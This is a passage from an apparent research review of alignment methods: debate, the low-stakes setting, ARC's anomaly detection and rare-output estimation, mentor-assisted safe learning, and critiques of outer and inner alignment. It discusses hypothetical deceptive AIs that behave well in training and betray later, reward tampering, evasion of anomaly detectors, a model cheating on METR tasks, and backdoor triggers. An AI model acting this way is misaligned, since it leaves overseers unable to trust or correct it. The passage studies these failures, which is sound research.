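In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

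In Elasky and colleagues' study, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a reply helps a weak judge. But the models in Elasky and colleagues' study had not been trained for thousands of steps to win debates, so there may have been less deception for a reply to correct.

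Human judges have a different problem, because they often start with a mistaken belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

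Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The best result came from groups of judges whose votes carried different weights, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test doesn't support this (p = 1.0).

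The results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, so adding more judges would not reliably cancel their errors.

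People can correct their beliefs with help from AI systems that know more than they do, which is encouraging. But a judge who chose at random would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for training. Errors from a shared false belief would not average out over many decisions, and an AI could learn to exploit them.

Supervision may also get harder as the overseen system improves. Elasky and colleagues report that, in 2025, Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games, including debate. For a fixed gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger.

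### Is the low-stakes problem mostly solved?

A later reviewer of Christiano's post on the low-stakes setting thought existing techniques were good enough to consider alignment in that setting mostly solved, though they did not expect a formal proof because of edge cases. If low stakes isolate the problem of finding a good objective, as Christiano argued, then outer alignment would be mostly solved too.

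This reasonably describes tasks whose results people can check soon afterwards. If a van arrives late, the manager finds out that day, and developers can correct the score before the mistake does much harm. There is also evidence that AI systems can help make such corrections. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. But showing that a failure has become rarer requires a way to recognise it, and the hard part of ELK concerns failures that people can't recognise.

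AI models still fail in ways that people can recognise. In June 2026 the research organisation METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating. Cheating on a test task does little direct harm, and METR could identify it, so such cheating is close to the easiest kind of low-stakes failure. OpenAI may not have used the best methods available, or may have accepted some cheating in exchange for other improvements. But if a leading developer's model cheats often enough to change such a measurement, the problem is not solved in practice, even if it may be solvable in principle.

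Chen and colleagues' result suggests that researchers can fix many failures once they have a test for them, while METR's suggests that the training used for deployed models leaves some obvious failures in place. Both could be true, but neither shows whether anyone can score decisions that people don't understand.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much remains to be done even in a favourable case. Christiano's low-stakes goal requires the average loss per decision to shrink towards zero over a long run. Debate's best accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below that of training on correct answers, the experiment's closest approximation to a perfect objective. If that gap persisted, the model trained with debate would give about 26,000 more wrong answers per million problems, however long it was used. This comparison involves only one model and one kind of task, and better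 versions of debate may narrow the gap. But a judge can check each step in mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues expect that telling sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning may be substantially harder in subjects without clear answers.

The reviewer also cited a shift in stories about AI risk, which now rely more on a deceptive AI that changes the world suddenly. This may only reflect what researchers find most worrying. Most of Christiano's story of factories and auditors is low-stakes, and the people in it can no longer follow the AI systems' work. No debate experiment has yet tested judges in that position, because the researchers always chose questions whose answers they already knew.

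## Do these tools help against rare, catastrophic failures?

An average-case guarantee limits how much harm a system does per decision over a long run, while a worst-case guarantee limits the harm from any single decision. The low-stakes setting requires only an average-case guarantee, which a system can meet even if it does something terrible once.

Suppose a warehouse AI makes a quadrillion decisions (10¹⁵), and one of them fills the building with ammonia. If that failure is as bad as a billion wasted hours, it adds only a millionth of an hour to the average loss per decision, which nobody looking only at averages would notice. Training probably wouldn't catch it either, because a trillion training decisions would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a one-in-a-quadrillion case.

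Christiano's regret bound promises nothing in such a case, because it grows with the most that a single decision can cost.

People also need time to respond, and they may not know at first that a system has done anything wrong. Suppose a warehouse AI spends three days altering a supplier's records, and its developers need another week to trace the changes to the AI. Latency in Christiano's sense is longer still, because it runs until the developers have retrained the system.

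Better monitoring could shorten the delay. But if the developers can't find the cause until ten days after the tampering begins, the setting is low-stakes only if the AI can't do much damage in those ten days.

Christiano still expected work on objectives to help with catastrophic failures, for two reasons. First, other safety methods need a specification of bad behaviour, and a good objective should resemble one. Second, a method for extracting the information a model has learned should reveal misbehaviour that the model represents internally.

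### Where adversarial training needs a specification

Suppose the warehouse AI controls the refrigeration plant, and its developers want to be sure it will never release ammonia. One round of adversarial training might go like this:

1. The developers write a test that looks at a decision and returns 1 if it is unacceptable and 0 if it isn't.
2. They search for situations in which the AI makes a decision that the test marks 1. They may use another AI for this.
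3. They add those situations to the training data, with low scores for the unacceptable decisions and higher scores for acceptable ones.
4. They retrain the AI and search again, and they stop when the search finds nothing.

The specification is the test in step 1, and every later step depends on it. It determines what the search looks for, which decisions get low scores, and when the developers stop. If the test counts only leaks that a sensor reports, the search will never return a plan that disables the sensor before causing a leak. Verification has the same weakness. It replaces the search with a proof that no situation in some range makes the test return 1, but the proof covers only the test as written, even if the developers meant something else.

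Christiano's first reason is therefore sound, within limits. The test is easier to write than a full objective in that it only has to pick out disasters, not rank two reasonable van routes. But it is also harder, because an adversarial search generates new situations and will tend to find the ones the test gets wrong, while a low-stakes objective only needs to be accurate in situations that actually arise.

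Even with a perfect test, developers still have to find the inputs that cause harm. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a model trained against one search method often remains vulnerable to others. They also give the example of a network that does harm only when its input produces one particular code under SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a fixed-length code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so developers could search for years and find nothing.

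A deceptive AI could create a similar difficulty without any cryptography. It might look for signs that it is no longer in training, and behave badly only when it finds them. Developers would then have to imitate real use convincingly, including details they may not know the AI relies on.

### Checking whether a model behaves for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has spent years on methods related to Christiano's second reason. Its work on eliciting latent knowledge tried to train a network to report what it knew about a diamond in a vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, Christiano suggested checking why the network predicts what it does, instead of asking it a question. The check has three steps:

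- Collect cases in which the cameras show the diamond and people are sure it is really there.
- Find an explanation, in terms of the network's internal calculations, for why it predicts those pictures.
- When the network predicts the same picture for a new plan, test whether the same explanation accounts for it.

In ordinary cases, the explanation for the picture might be that light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the atoms didn't stay where they were. Christiano thought that even a perfect replica would fail the test. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't move them, but here someone made a large disturbance designed to leave the picture unchanged.

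He hoped the same check would work on a deceptive AI. He imagined a network that predicts videos but whose goal is to make paperclips. In training, it predicts accurately in order to survive. Its answers vary only because the videos do, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Once in use, it changes strategy and gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. A detector that distinguished a change in strategy from a change in the videos could flag the first false answer, and the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case.

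Christiano acknowledged that this might not be enough when stakes are high. Shutting the system down could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case correctly.

He proposed backdoors as an early test. An attacker trains a network to behave normally except when its input contains a hidden trigger. The detector sees an input with the trigger and has to recognise that the network is producing its output in an unusual way. He expected this to be much easier than discovering the backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

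Experiments have given the general approach limited support. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes detectors designed to trace how a language model reached its output. They worked very well on many tasks but did not consistently beat simpler detectors that only flagged unusual internal activity. Detection improved when the researchers judged a whole batch of cases together, but that is little help against a single disastrous decision.

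### False alarms and consistent schemers

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubtful that its plans would succeed. He explained why in a series of posts, beginning with Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand objections to its research.

Matolcsi's main worry about anomaly detection is that nobody knows how to separate harmful anomalies from harmless ones. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with tiny robots, which never appeared in the training cases. The AI shoots them down with tiny robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but it is unclear whether it appears on camera for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspected that a detector might sound the alarm even when a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger cases. He admitted that it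 was hard even to say what they disagreed about, since no one had an algorithm.

A looser definition of "the usual reason" would cause fewer false alarms, but a deceptive AI might also go undetected. Such an AI might always do whatever best increases its long-term power. The same reason would then explain both its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal, so the betrayal might not count as an anomaly.

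ARC considered detecting camera tampering by cancelling half of the AI's actions and checking whether the cameras' pictures match. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. If the AI was tampering with the cameras, one may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this was clever but had several objections. For example, if the AI is protecting the cameras from a robber, cancelling half of its actions lets the robber tamper with only some of the cameras, so the pictures disagree although the AI did nothing wrong.

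He also considers a case where developers have a slow AI that they trust completely and want to use a faster one that they don't trust. The slow AI serves as a specification, so they can define an anomaly exactly, as any case where the fast AI does something the slow one wouldn't. They then need to detect these cases without running the slow AI each time.

In Matolcsi's chess example, the slow player searches every possible continuation, and the fast one is a neural network that usually chooses the same moves. He couldn't see how anyone would match the network's internal calculations to parts of the exhaustive search to find out when it was losing on purpose. If he is right, a researcher could have a perfect specification of bad behaviour and still be far from preventing it.

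*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which appeared by June 2026, says that ARC's work on anomaly detection is now "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has expressed the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The post gives one researcher's view, and he says many of his colleagues are still optimistic. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, though he can't say how it would work.

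### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

ARC's other approach is to estimate how likely a model is to do something terrible, even if nobody has seen it happen. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tried a small version of this on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output.

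To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters, using about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

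Wu and Hilton compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling chooses inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects for having done so. If the method makes an input 1,000 times as common as it should be, each success with that input counts as only a thousandth of a success.
- Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to guess what would happen on rarer ones. The better of the two versions splits the final internal state from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method counts how many would produce the token.

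Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The split-and-recombine method came second, and a simpler kind of extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton were still more interested in extrapolation, because developers might train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster. With importance sampling, that means finding inputs that cause the disaster and training on them, which is adversarial training again. Extrapolation doesn't require finding such an input. In the SHA-256 example, treating the codes as random makes it easy to estimate how often a given code will occur, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

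In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same models and found serious faults in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find any suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't know in practice. The split-and-recombine method overestimated their probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. It treats the two parts of each state as independent, when they are only uncorrelated.

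Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine steps that each happen one time in ten. The method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, makes variations on them and repeats this until some produce it. Its estimates were less biased overall but more scattered, and a few were far too low.

Which method is best depends on how bad each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the split-and-recombine method beat theirs. Developers worried about a catastrophe would probably want that penalty, because they might take an estimate near zero as evidence that the system is safe.

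These experiments concern single tokens from tiny models, where the rare event is trivial to define. For anything more realistic, developers again need a specification. Wu and Hilton suggest formally defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The estimate would then omit any bug that GPT-4 can't recognise. Developers who estimate the probability of a catastrophe this way need to solve much of the same problem as those who score ordinary decisions.

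### ARC's present plan

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how these tools might be used together. Developers would watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure it acquires, and give that record to an estimator as advice. The estimator would use the advice and a description of the situations the network will encounter to work out the probability of a catastrophe. The developers would then train the network to make that probability acceptably small.

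ARC wants the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't fully defined. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. The post illustrates this by asking what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do, a pollster would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that half of all numbers do and that checking one number gives no information about the others. It would then correct only for the 1,000 numbers it had checked, which gives about 50.000002%.

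The same caution makes sense for an AI that may have hidden bad behaviour, since good behaviour on a million test inputs may reveal nothing about the input that would trigger it. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on its starting assumption. ARC's answer is that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason, which someone could add as advice.

Its main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method passes an approximate description of all possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on any of them. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it estimated the average output more efficiently than sampling. Its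 advantage was larger for rarer events, which is what a method for preventing catastrophes would need. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't be hiding a plan. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the researchers are working on trained networks, which the methods must handle to be of practical use. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

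The plan depends on watching training because a finished network may be impossible to interpret. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from reading its code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, inspecting them would reveal nothing useful about its intentions.

ARC hopes that, during training, each fact the network learns can also be added to the advice. If the network later produced a plan that relied on chemistry unknown to people, the advice would include that chemistry, and the estimator could use it to predict the result. This is a more ambitious form of Christiano's second reason. The estimator would need to contain what the network has learned, but the network would not have to report it.

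The first reason also applies here, because the plan requires a mathematically defined function that says how good an output or a state of the world is. That function must distinguish making the world good from making people think it is good, which is the problem ARC began with. The post calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and says that ARC has spent very little time on it recently. So research on catastrophes seems to need a good objective, as Christiano expected, but ARC's earlier work on objectives hasn't yet supplied one.

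### Can anyone explain a trained network?

Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could find the explanations this plan needs. A language model has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which is just a fact about the data, with no deeper reason inside the network. But if an explanation may include brute facts like this, it might also include "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to". A deceptive AI could fit that description throughout training, and the explanation would not reveal the deception.

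Matolcsi reported that ARC hoped to limit the compute used to search for explanations and to guide the search with a measure of what was most important to explain, rather than separate facts that need explaining from facts that don't. He thought this would be extremely hard, because the search would have to uncover a hidden plan that had not affected the model's performance while ignoring countless other details that had not affected it either.

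In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave two main replies. The first was that ARC now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system. In chess, for example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a model's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing the same number of games. ARC would accept facts without explanation only for data from the outside world.

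The second reply was that the method would prefer simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes up very little of a network. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts about the data wouldn't select it.

These replies make ARC's claims easier to test, and the researcher said they would help ARC succeed or fail faster. They also make the task larger, because ARC must now explain all of a network's learned structure instead of only the parts that matter for safety. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

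The researcher also conceded his point that an AI guarding a vault might hire people or build a second AI to help, and that ARC's methods don't guarantee the second AI would be aligned. Another reply from ARC listed the objections its writer found most serious, including false alarms in anomaly detection and the risk that the estimator's errors would obscure a tiny probability.

### Learning safely by asking for help

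One mathematical result comes closer to what Christiano hoped for and doesn't require anyone to understand a network. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can refer a decision to a mentor before acting.

At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable disaster. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through the whole run safely. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the agent's. The aim is for regret and the share of steps where the agent asks the mentor to both approach zero as the run gets longer.

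Avoiding every catastrophic failure is a much stricter requirement than achieving a low average loss. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step has an excellent average loss, but only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster over a million steps.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that the aim is impossible in general. Their proof divides all situations into sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section doesn't help with the others. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the agent can't ask for advice about every section.

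Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent will guess wrong in about half of them, making around 450,000 wrong decisions. If each carries an average risk of one in 40,000, which the construction permits, the agent's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided one. Yet the agent's average risk per decision is only about one in 89,000, so it would score well on a test based on averages.

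The result changes under conditions that make the mentor's behaviour learnable:

- If two situations are similar, the mentor's action in one must be nearly as safe in the other. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. The extra risk can be at most some constant, L, times the distance between the situations.
- The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn online if disasters were impossible. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner, or it has finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on its complexity. In the second case, the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly.

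Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard online learning method called Hedge, which assigns a weight to each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random times and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. The second part is a safeguard. Before acting, the agent looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

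Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the safeguard limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they make the total regret and the share of referred decisions approach zero. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when there is no catastrophic risk, it can also learn that class when there is, provided it can ask for help.

This method extends a solution for an easier problem, learning in settings where mistakes are recoverable, to the harder problem of learning where some are not. It resembles the compiler in cryptography that turned protocols for honest participants into protocols that work even when participants cheat. The safeguard also limits a policy with bad aims, because the agent can act alone only by repeating something the mentor did in a similar situation.

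The cost of this safety depends heavily on *n*, the number of features needed to describe a situation. The bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of referred decisions shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Features (*n*) | Added chance of disaster | Decisions referred to the mentor |
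|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

With ten features, halving the share of referred decisions would require more than four trillion times as many decisions. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may do better in practice, but describing a warehouse would take far more than ten features.

The safeguard also works better when an AI chooses among a few familiar actions than when its work is open-ended. An AI that opens and closes valves will often repeat something its mentor has done, but an AI that writes software rarely will, so it would have to ask about almost everything. In either case, the safeguard depends on measuring similarity correctly. Opening a valve when a pipe is sealed may look almost identical to opening it when the pipe is cracked.

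Plaut and colleagues (2024) left open whether an agent could do this when its actions permanently change the situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for that case. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of decisions it makes, so it can earn high rewards while relying less on its mentor over time.

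The mentor in these results plays much the same role as a good objective in Christiano's argument. She has to know a safe action whenever the agent asks and give it before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. Their theorem measures the agent only against the mentor, so if she approves a dangerous plan because she can't understand it, an agent that learns to do the same has no regret.

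## What if alignment does not divide into outer and inner parts?

Some critics of the division between outer and inner alignment say that it describes failures badly. Others say that it makes alignment harder than it needs to be, or that it draws researchers to the wrong part of the problem. These complaints need separate answers, because a division that is useless for explaining an accident might still be a sensible way to plan research.

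### One failure, two diagnoses

Rohin Shah gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz. In its first scenario, an AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each one, and if they find it useful, they merge it and the AI earns a reward. The programmers never misjudge a pull request during training. After deployment, the AI imprisons people and makes them spend all day merging useless changes.

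The second scenario adds that the AI had noticed it was being trained and wrote useful code only to win the programmers' trust, because it was already planning to take over.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more detail. If the second is clearly inner, the first must be inner or ambiguous. Shah reports that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it.

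One source of confusion is that nobody has said what the AI's reward would be for a change that a prisoner merges. The programmers' verdicts in training fit more than one rule. There is also room to disagree about what counts as good feedback. Each choice leads to a different diagnosis of the second scenario:

| Test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Would the AI's later behaviour earn a high reward, if the reward is for getting a change merged? | Yes, so outer |
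| Would it earn a high reward, if the reward is for code that implements what people asked for? | No, so inner |
| Did training reward only useful code? | Yes, so inner |
| Did training reward only useful code written for good reasons? | No, so outer |

A reader pointed out to Shah another weakness in the first two tests. They depend on a reward that nobody ever gave, which therefore can't have influenced the AI.

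*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) begins with a test like those two. Developers put a trained system in a new environment without retraining it, and it competently does something undesirable. The failure is outer if the original reward function would score that behaviour highly, and inner if it would score it poorly. Ngo accepts that the test breaks down when the new environment is very different from the training one, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

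He then asks how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. The failure is outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and inner if the system was strongly inclined towards the bad behaviour whatever the rewards. The rewards and the system's inclinations both contribute to everything it does, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

In another version, Ngo defines a system's goals as internal representations of outcomes that closely track its estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. A system is misaligned if the goals it values for their own sake fit poorly with what people want. A system with no such goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

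Ngo's answers can change as techniques improve. Developers now reward a system for what it does. If they learn to also reward it for what happens inside it, they could prevent failures that no reward can prevent today, and those would count as outer failures instead of inner ones. Ngo welcomes this because a failure is easier to fix when developers can trace it to a reward. Work on eliciting latent knowledge has a similar aim, but it counts as outer alignment only if good feedback must account for an AI's reasons.

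Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, attributes much of the confusion to an unstated division of labour between the reward and the training process. If a narrow AI kidnapped someone, its developers might feel that training should have taught it not to, even if the reward never mentioned kidnapping. If a general AI did the same, they might expect the reward to have covered it. Leong proposes deciding in advance which jobs belong to the reward and which to the training process.

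A comment on Leong's post adds that people use "outer" and "inner" both for dangers and for parts of a plan. Developers don't have to address each danger with the matching part. AI control, for example, tries to limit the harm a misaligned AI can do, so it addresses inner misalignment without achieving inner alignment.

Shah reached a similar conclusion. He would stop sorting failures into outer and inner, and keep the distinction only as one way to organise a plan. In that plan, the developers first decide what good feedback is, then build a process that gives it, then look for new situations where the AI would still act badly. He would also avoid the two terms, because they mislead people.

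This criticism barely weakens the warm-up strategy. Christiano also used "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" mainly to describe a kind of plan, and his low-stakes problem doesn't need either term. Shah notes that the lowstakes idea can't be used to classify real failures, because he considers the real world always high-stakes.

### How quickly can feedback change a goal?

Ngo's last framing concerns systems that keep learning while people use them, as in the low-stakes setting. Such a system might readily change its goals when people penalise it, or its goals might survive many penalties, because it may be easier to change an AI's beliefs than its goals. Ngo compares this to people, who often keep childhood desires despite a lot of discouragement.

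He uses Christiano's idea of stakes to decide how quickly feedback must change the system's goals. He counts a failure during use as outer if it happens in a low-stakes setting and better feedback could have changed those goals in time to prevent a catastrophe.

Stubborn goals are not necessarily a problem for Christiano's argument. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, each of which can lose at most a millionth of the total value. If people have to penalise 10,000 bad decisions before the AI stops making them, those decisions lose at most 1% of the value. This limit doesn't hold if the AI learns to misbehave only where people won't notice, but then its bad decisions receive good scores, so the fault is in the objective.

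### Turner's case against the two-step plan

Alex Turner makes the more radical complaint in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He quotes Christiano describing the two-step plan to Filan, and takes the plan to require an objective that stays accurate however hard a clever AI tries to score well on it, and an AI that cares only about that objective. Turner thinks that each may be harder to achieve than the whole of alignment, and that developers don't need either.

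Turner's argument against the objective uses an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Suppose its objective is the number of diamonds that a very intelligent judge expects from a plan. The AI would then make diamonds only as a way of raising the judge's estimate. If some strange plan would confuse the judge into giving an enormous number, the AI would try to find that plan. There are so many possible plans that Turner is 95% confident any such objective can be exploited. The developers would be building both a superintelligence that looks for the judge's mistakes and a judge that has to withstand it.

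Turner adds that no physical scoring device can be completely safe to maximise, because the AI can always get a higher number by altering the device. Penalties for tampering don't solve this if the AI cares about its total over a long time. Suppose honest work earns one point a day, while an AI that tampers loses 1,000 points on the first day but can award itself 1,000 points every day after that. By the end of the third day, the AI that tampered has 1,000 points, compared with three for honest work.

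Turner also points out that researchers have failed to write down a safe objective for human values, which are complicated, and for simpler goals such as making diamonds or copying a single strawberry. If complexity were the main obstacle, the simpler goals should have been much easier. He concludes that the obstacle is the attempt to write an objective that is safe to maximise.

Turner prefers to think of a training objective as a chisel. Each reward changes the network a little, and what matters is the network that results. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps produce the dog she wants, even though she doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible. In the same way, a reward that would be disastrous to maximise might still produce a good AI. Turner's example is rewarding an AI whenever it makes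 someone smile. He says nobody knows what this would produce, and he doesn't claim that it would work.

His argument against the devoted AI is based on how people behave. Reward circuits in the human brain shape what people come to value, but people don't spend their lives maximising the output of those circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't doing so. Turner describes a woman who came closer than most people to maximising her reward. Doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain, and she found that it could also give her intense pleasure. For two years she neglected her family and her hygiene to keep pressing the button.

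By the usual definitions, then, humane values come from a failure of inner alignment. Turner argues that anyone who insists on inner alignment is ruling out the only process known to have produced such values. He treats this as modest evidence, worth "around a bit or so", enough to roughly double the odds against the outer and inner approach. He grants that an AI may learn very differently from a person.

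Turner also sees no need for an AI to have only one goal. An AI that strongly valued both people's safety and paperclips might protect people and make paperclips. He admits this depends on how an AI's values would combine, which he had not worked out.

### How much of this applies to Christiano?

In a comment on a draft of the essay, Christiano said that the reward only has to track how good a decision is in the situations the AI can reach, closely enough that the AI can't predict where the reward will be wrong. This is much less demanding than grading every imaginable plan correctly, but it is still hard to achieve, because an AI that knows its raters can't recognise a certain kind of camera tampering can predict exactly where the reward will be wrong.

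The low-stakes problem also doesn't require the AI to care about the objective, so Turner's argument against devotion applies only to the two-step plan.

Turner thinks feedback from continued training hardly matters late in development, because a superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could secretly set its own learning rate to zero. Christiano's low-stakes assumption rules this out. If Turner is right, the assumption will stop being true once AI is capable enough, and developers should concentrate on the period before then.

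Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms "outer" and "inner", has accepted part of the criticism. In a passage Turner quotes, Hubinger says the terminology's biggest mistake was to treat one route to an aligned model as the only correct one. On that route, developers first look for a loss function that is itself aligned, and then for a model that optimises for it.

Turner and Hubinger still disagreed about how carefully developers need to score an AI. Turner imagines training an AI to find gold coins in mazes. He watches through a window and presses a reward button when the AI seems to have reached the coin. An AI could fool him by covering the window with a convincing screen, but one that wanted gold coins would have no reason to. Turner wrote Hubinger's side of the conversation, which Hubinger called a reasonable account of his view. In it, Hubinger agrees in principle but expects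 that developers would have to worry about trickery in practice, both to rule out an AI that wants something else, such as silver coins, and to discourage deception during training.

Hubinger's reply is stronger than it may look. Training has to produce the AI that wants coins, and wherever the trainer can be fooled, an AI that fools him scores at least as well as that one. Friedl and colleagues' result about predictable mistakes by evaluators also supports this. The reward doesn't have to match the goal the AI should end up with, but the trainer still has to be able to tell which behavior he is rewarding.

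One reader accepted all of Turner's chisel argument but drew the opposite conclusion about how hard alignment is. The reader argued that if rewards don't determine what an AI will want, developers have even less control over it than they thought. Turner agrees that alignment is still hard. He thinks the central problem is predicting how rewards shape the way a network generalises, and he said he would become more pessimistic about this approach if it produced no experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

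Turner's warnings also apply to some work on catastrophes. He describes an approach used by Daniel Ziegler, partly inspired by the low-stakes problem, which asks for correct grades in every training situation the AI can understand and an acceptable decision in every situation after that. Turner thinks both demands are excessive and that pursuing the second could backfire. Suppose adversarial training puts a kind AI in a situation where it believes that someone is dying outside the laboratory and that asking permission to leave would take too long. It leaves, and the developers penalise it for escaping, which may teach it to care less about people who are dying.

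### Christiano's own view of the split

Christiano agrees with his critics that the division is temporary. He and Filan also discussed separating good behaviour in familiar situations from good behaviour in new ones, and separating average performance from sudden catastrophes. Christiano thinks all three divisions roughly match, but he doesn't expect the techniques that eventually work to fit any of them. He said it would be unclear in hindsight which technique had solved which part.

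Christiano uses the divisions to decide what to assume in a particular project. This is a weaker claim than the one Turner attacks, and Turner acknowledges that he isn't describing Christiano's favourite plan. Christiano still runs a different risk, because a method designed for only one part may be a poor place to start if the final techniques deal with both at once. He is betting that the problems he meets, such as finding out what a model knows, will come up again whatever the final techniques look like.

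### When a correct reward produces the wrong goal

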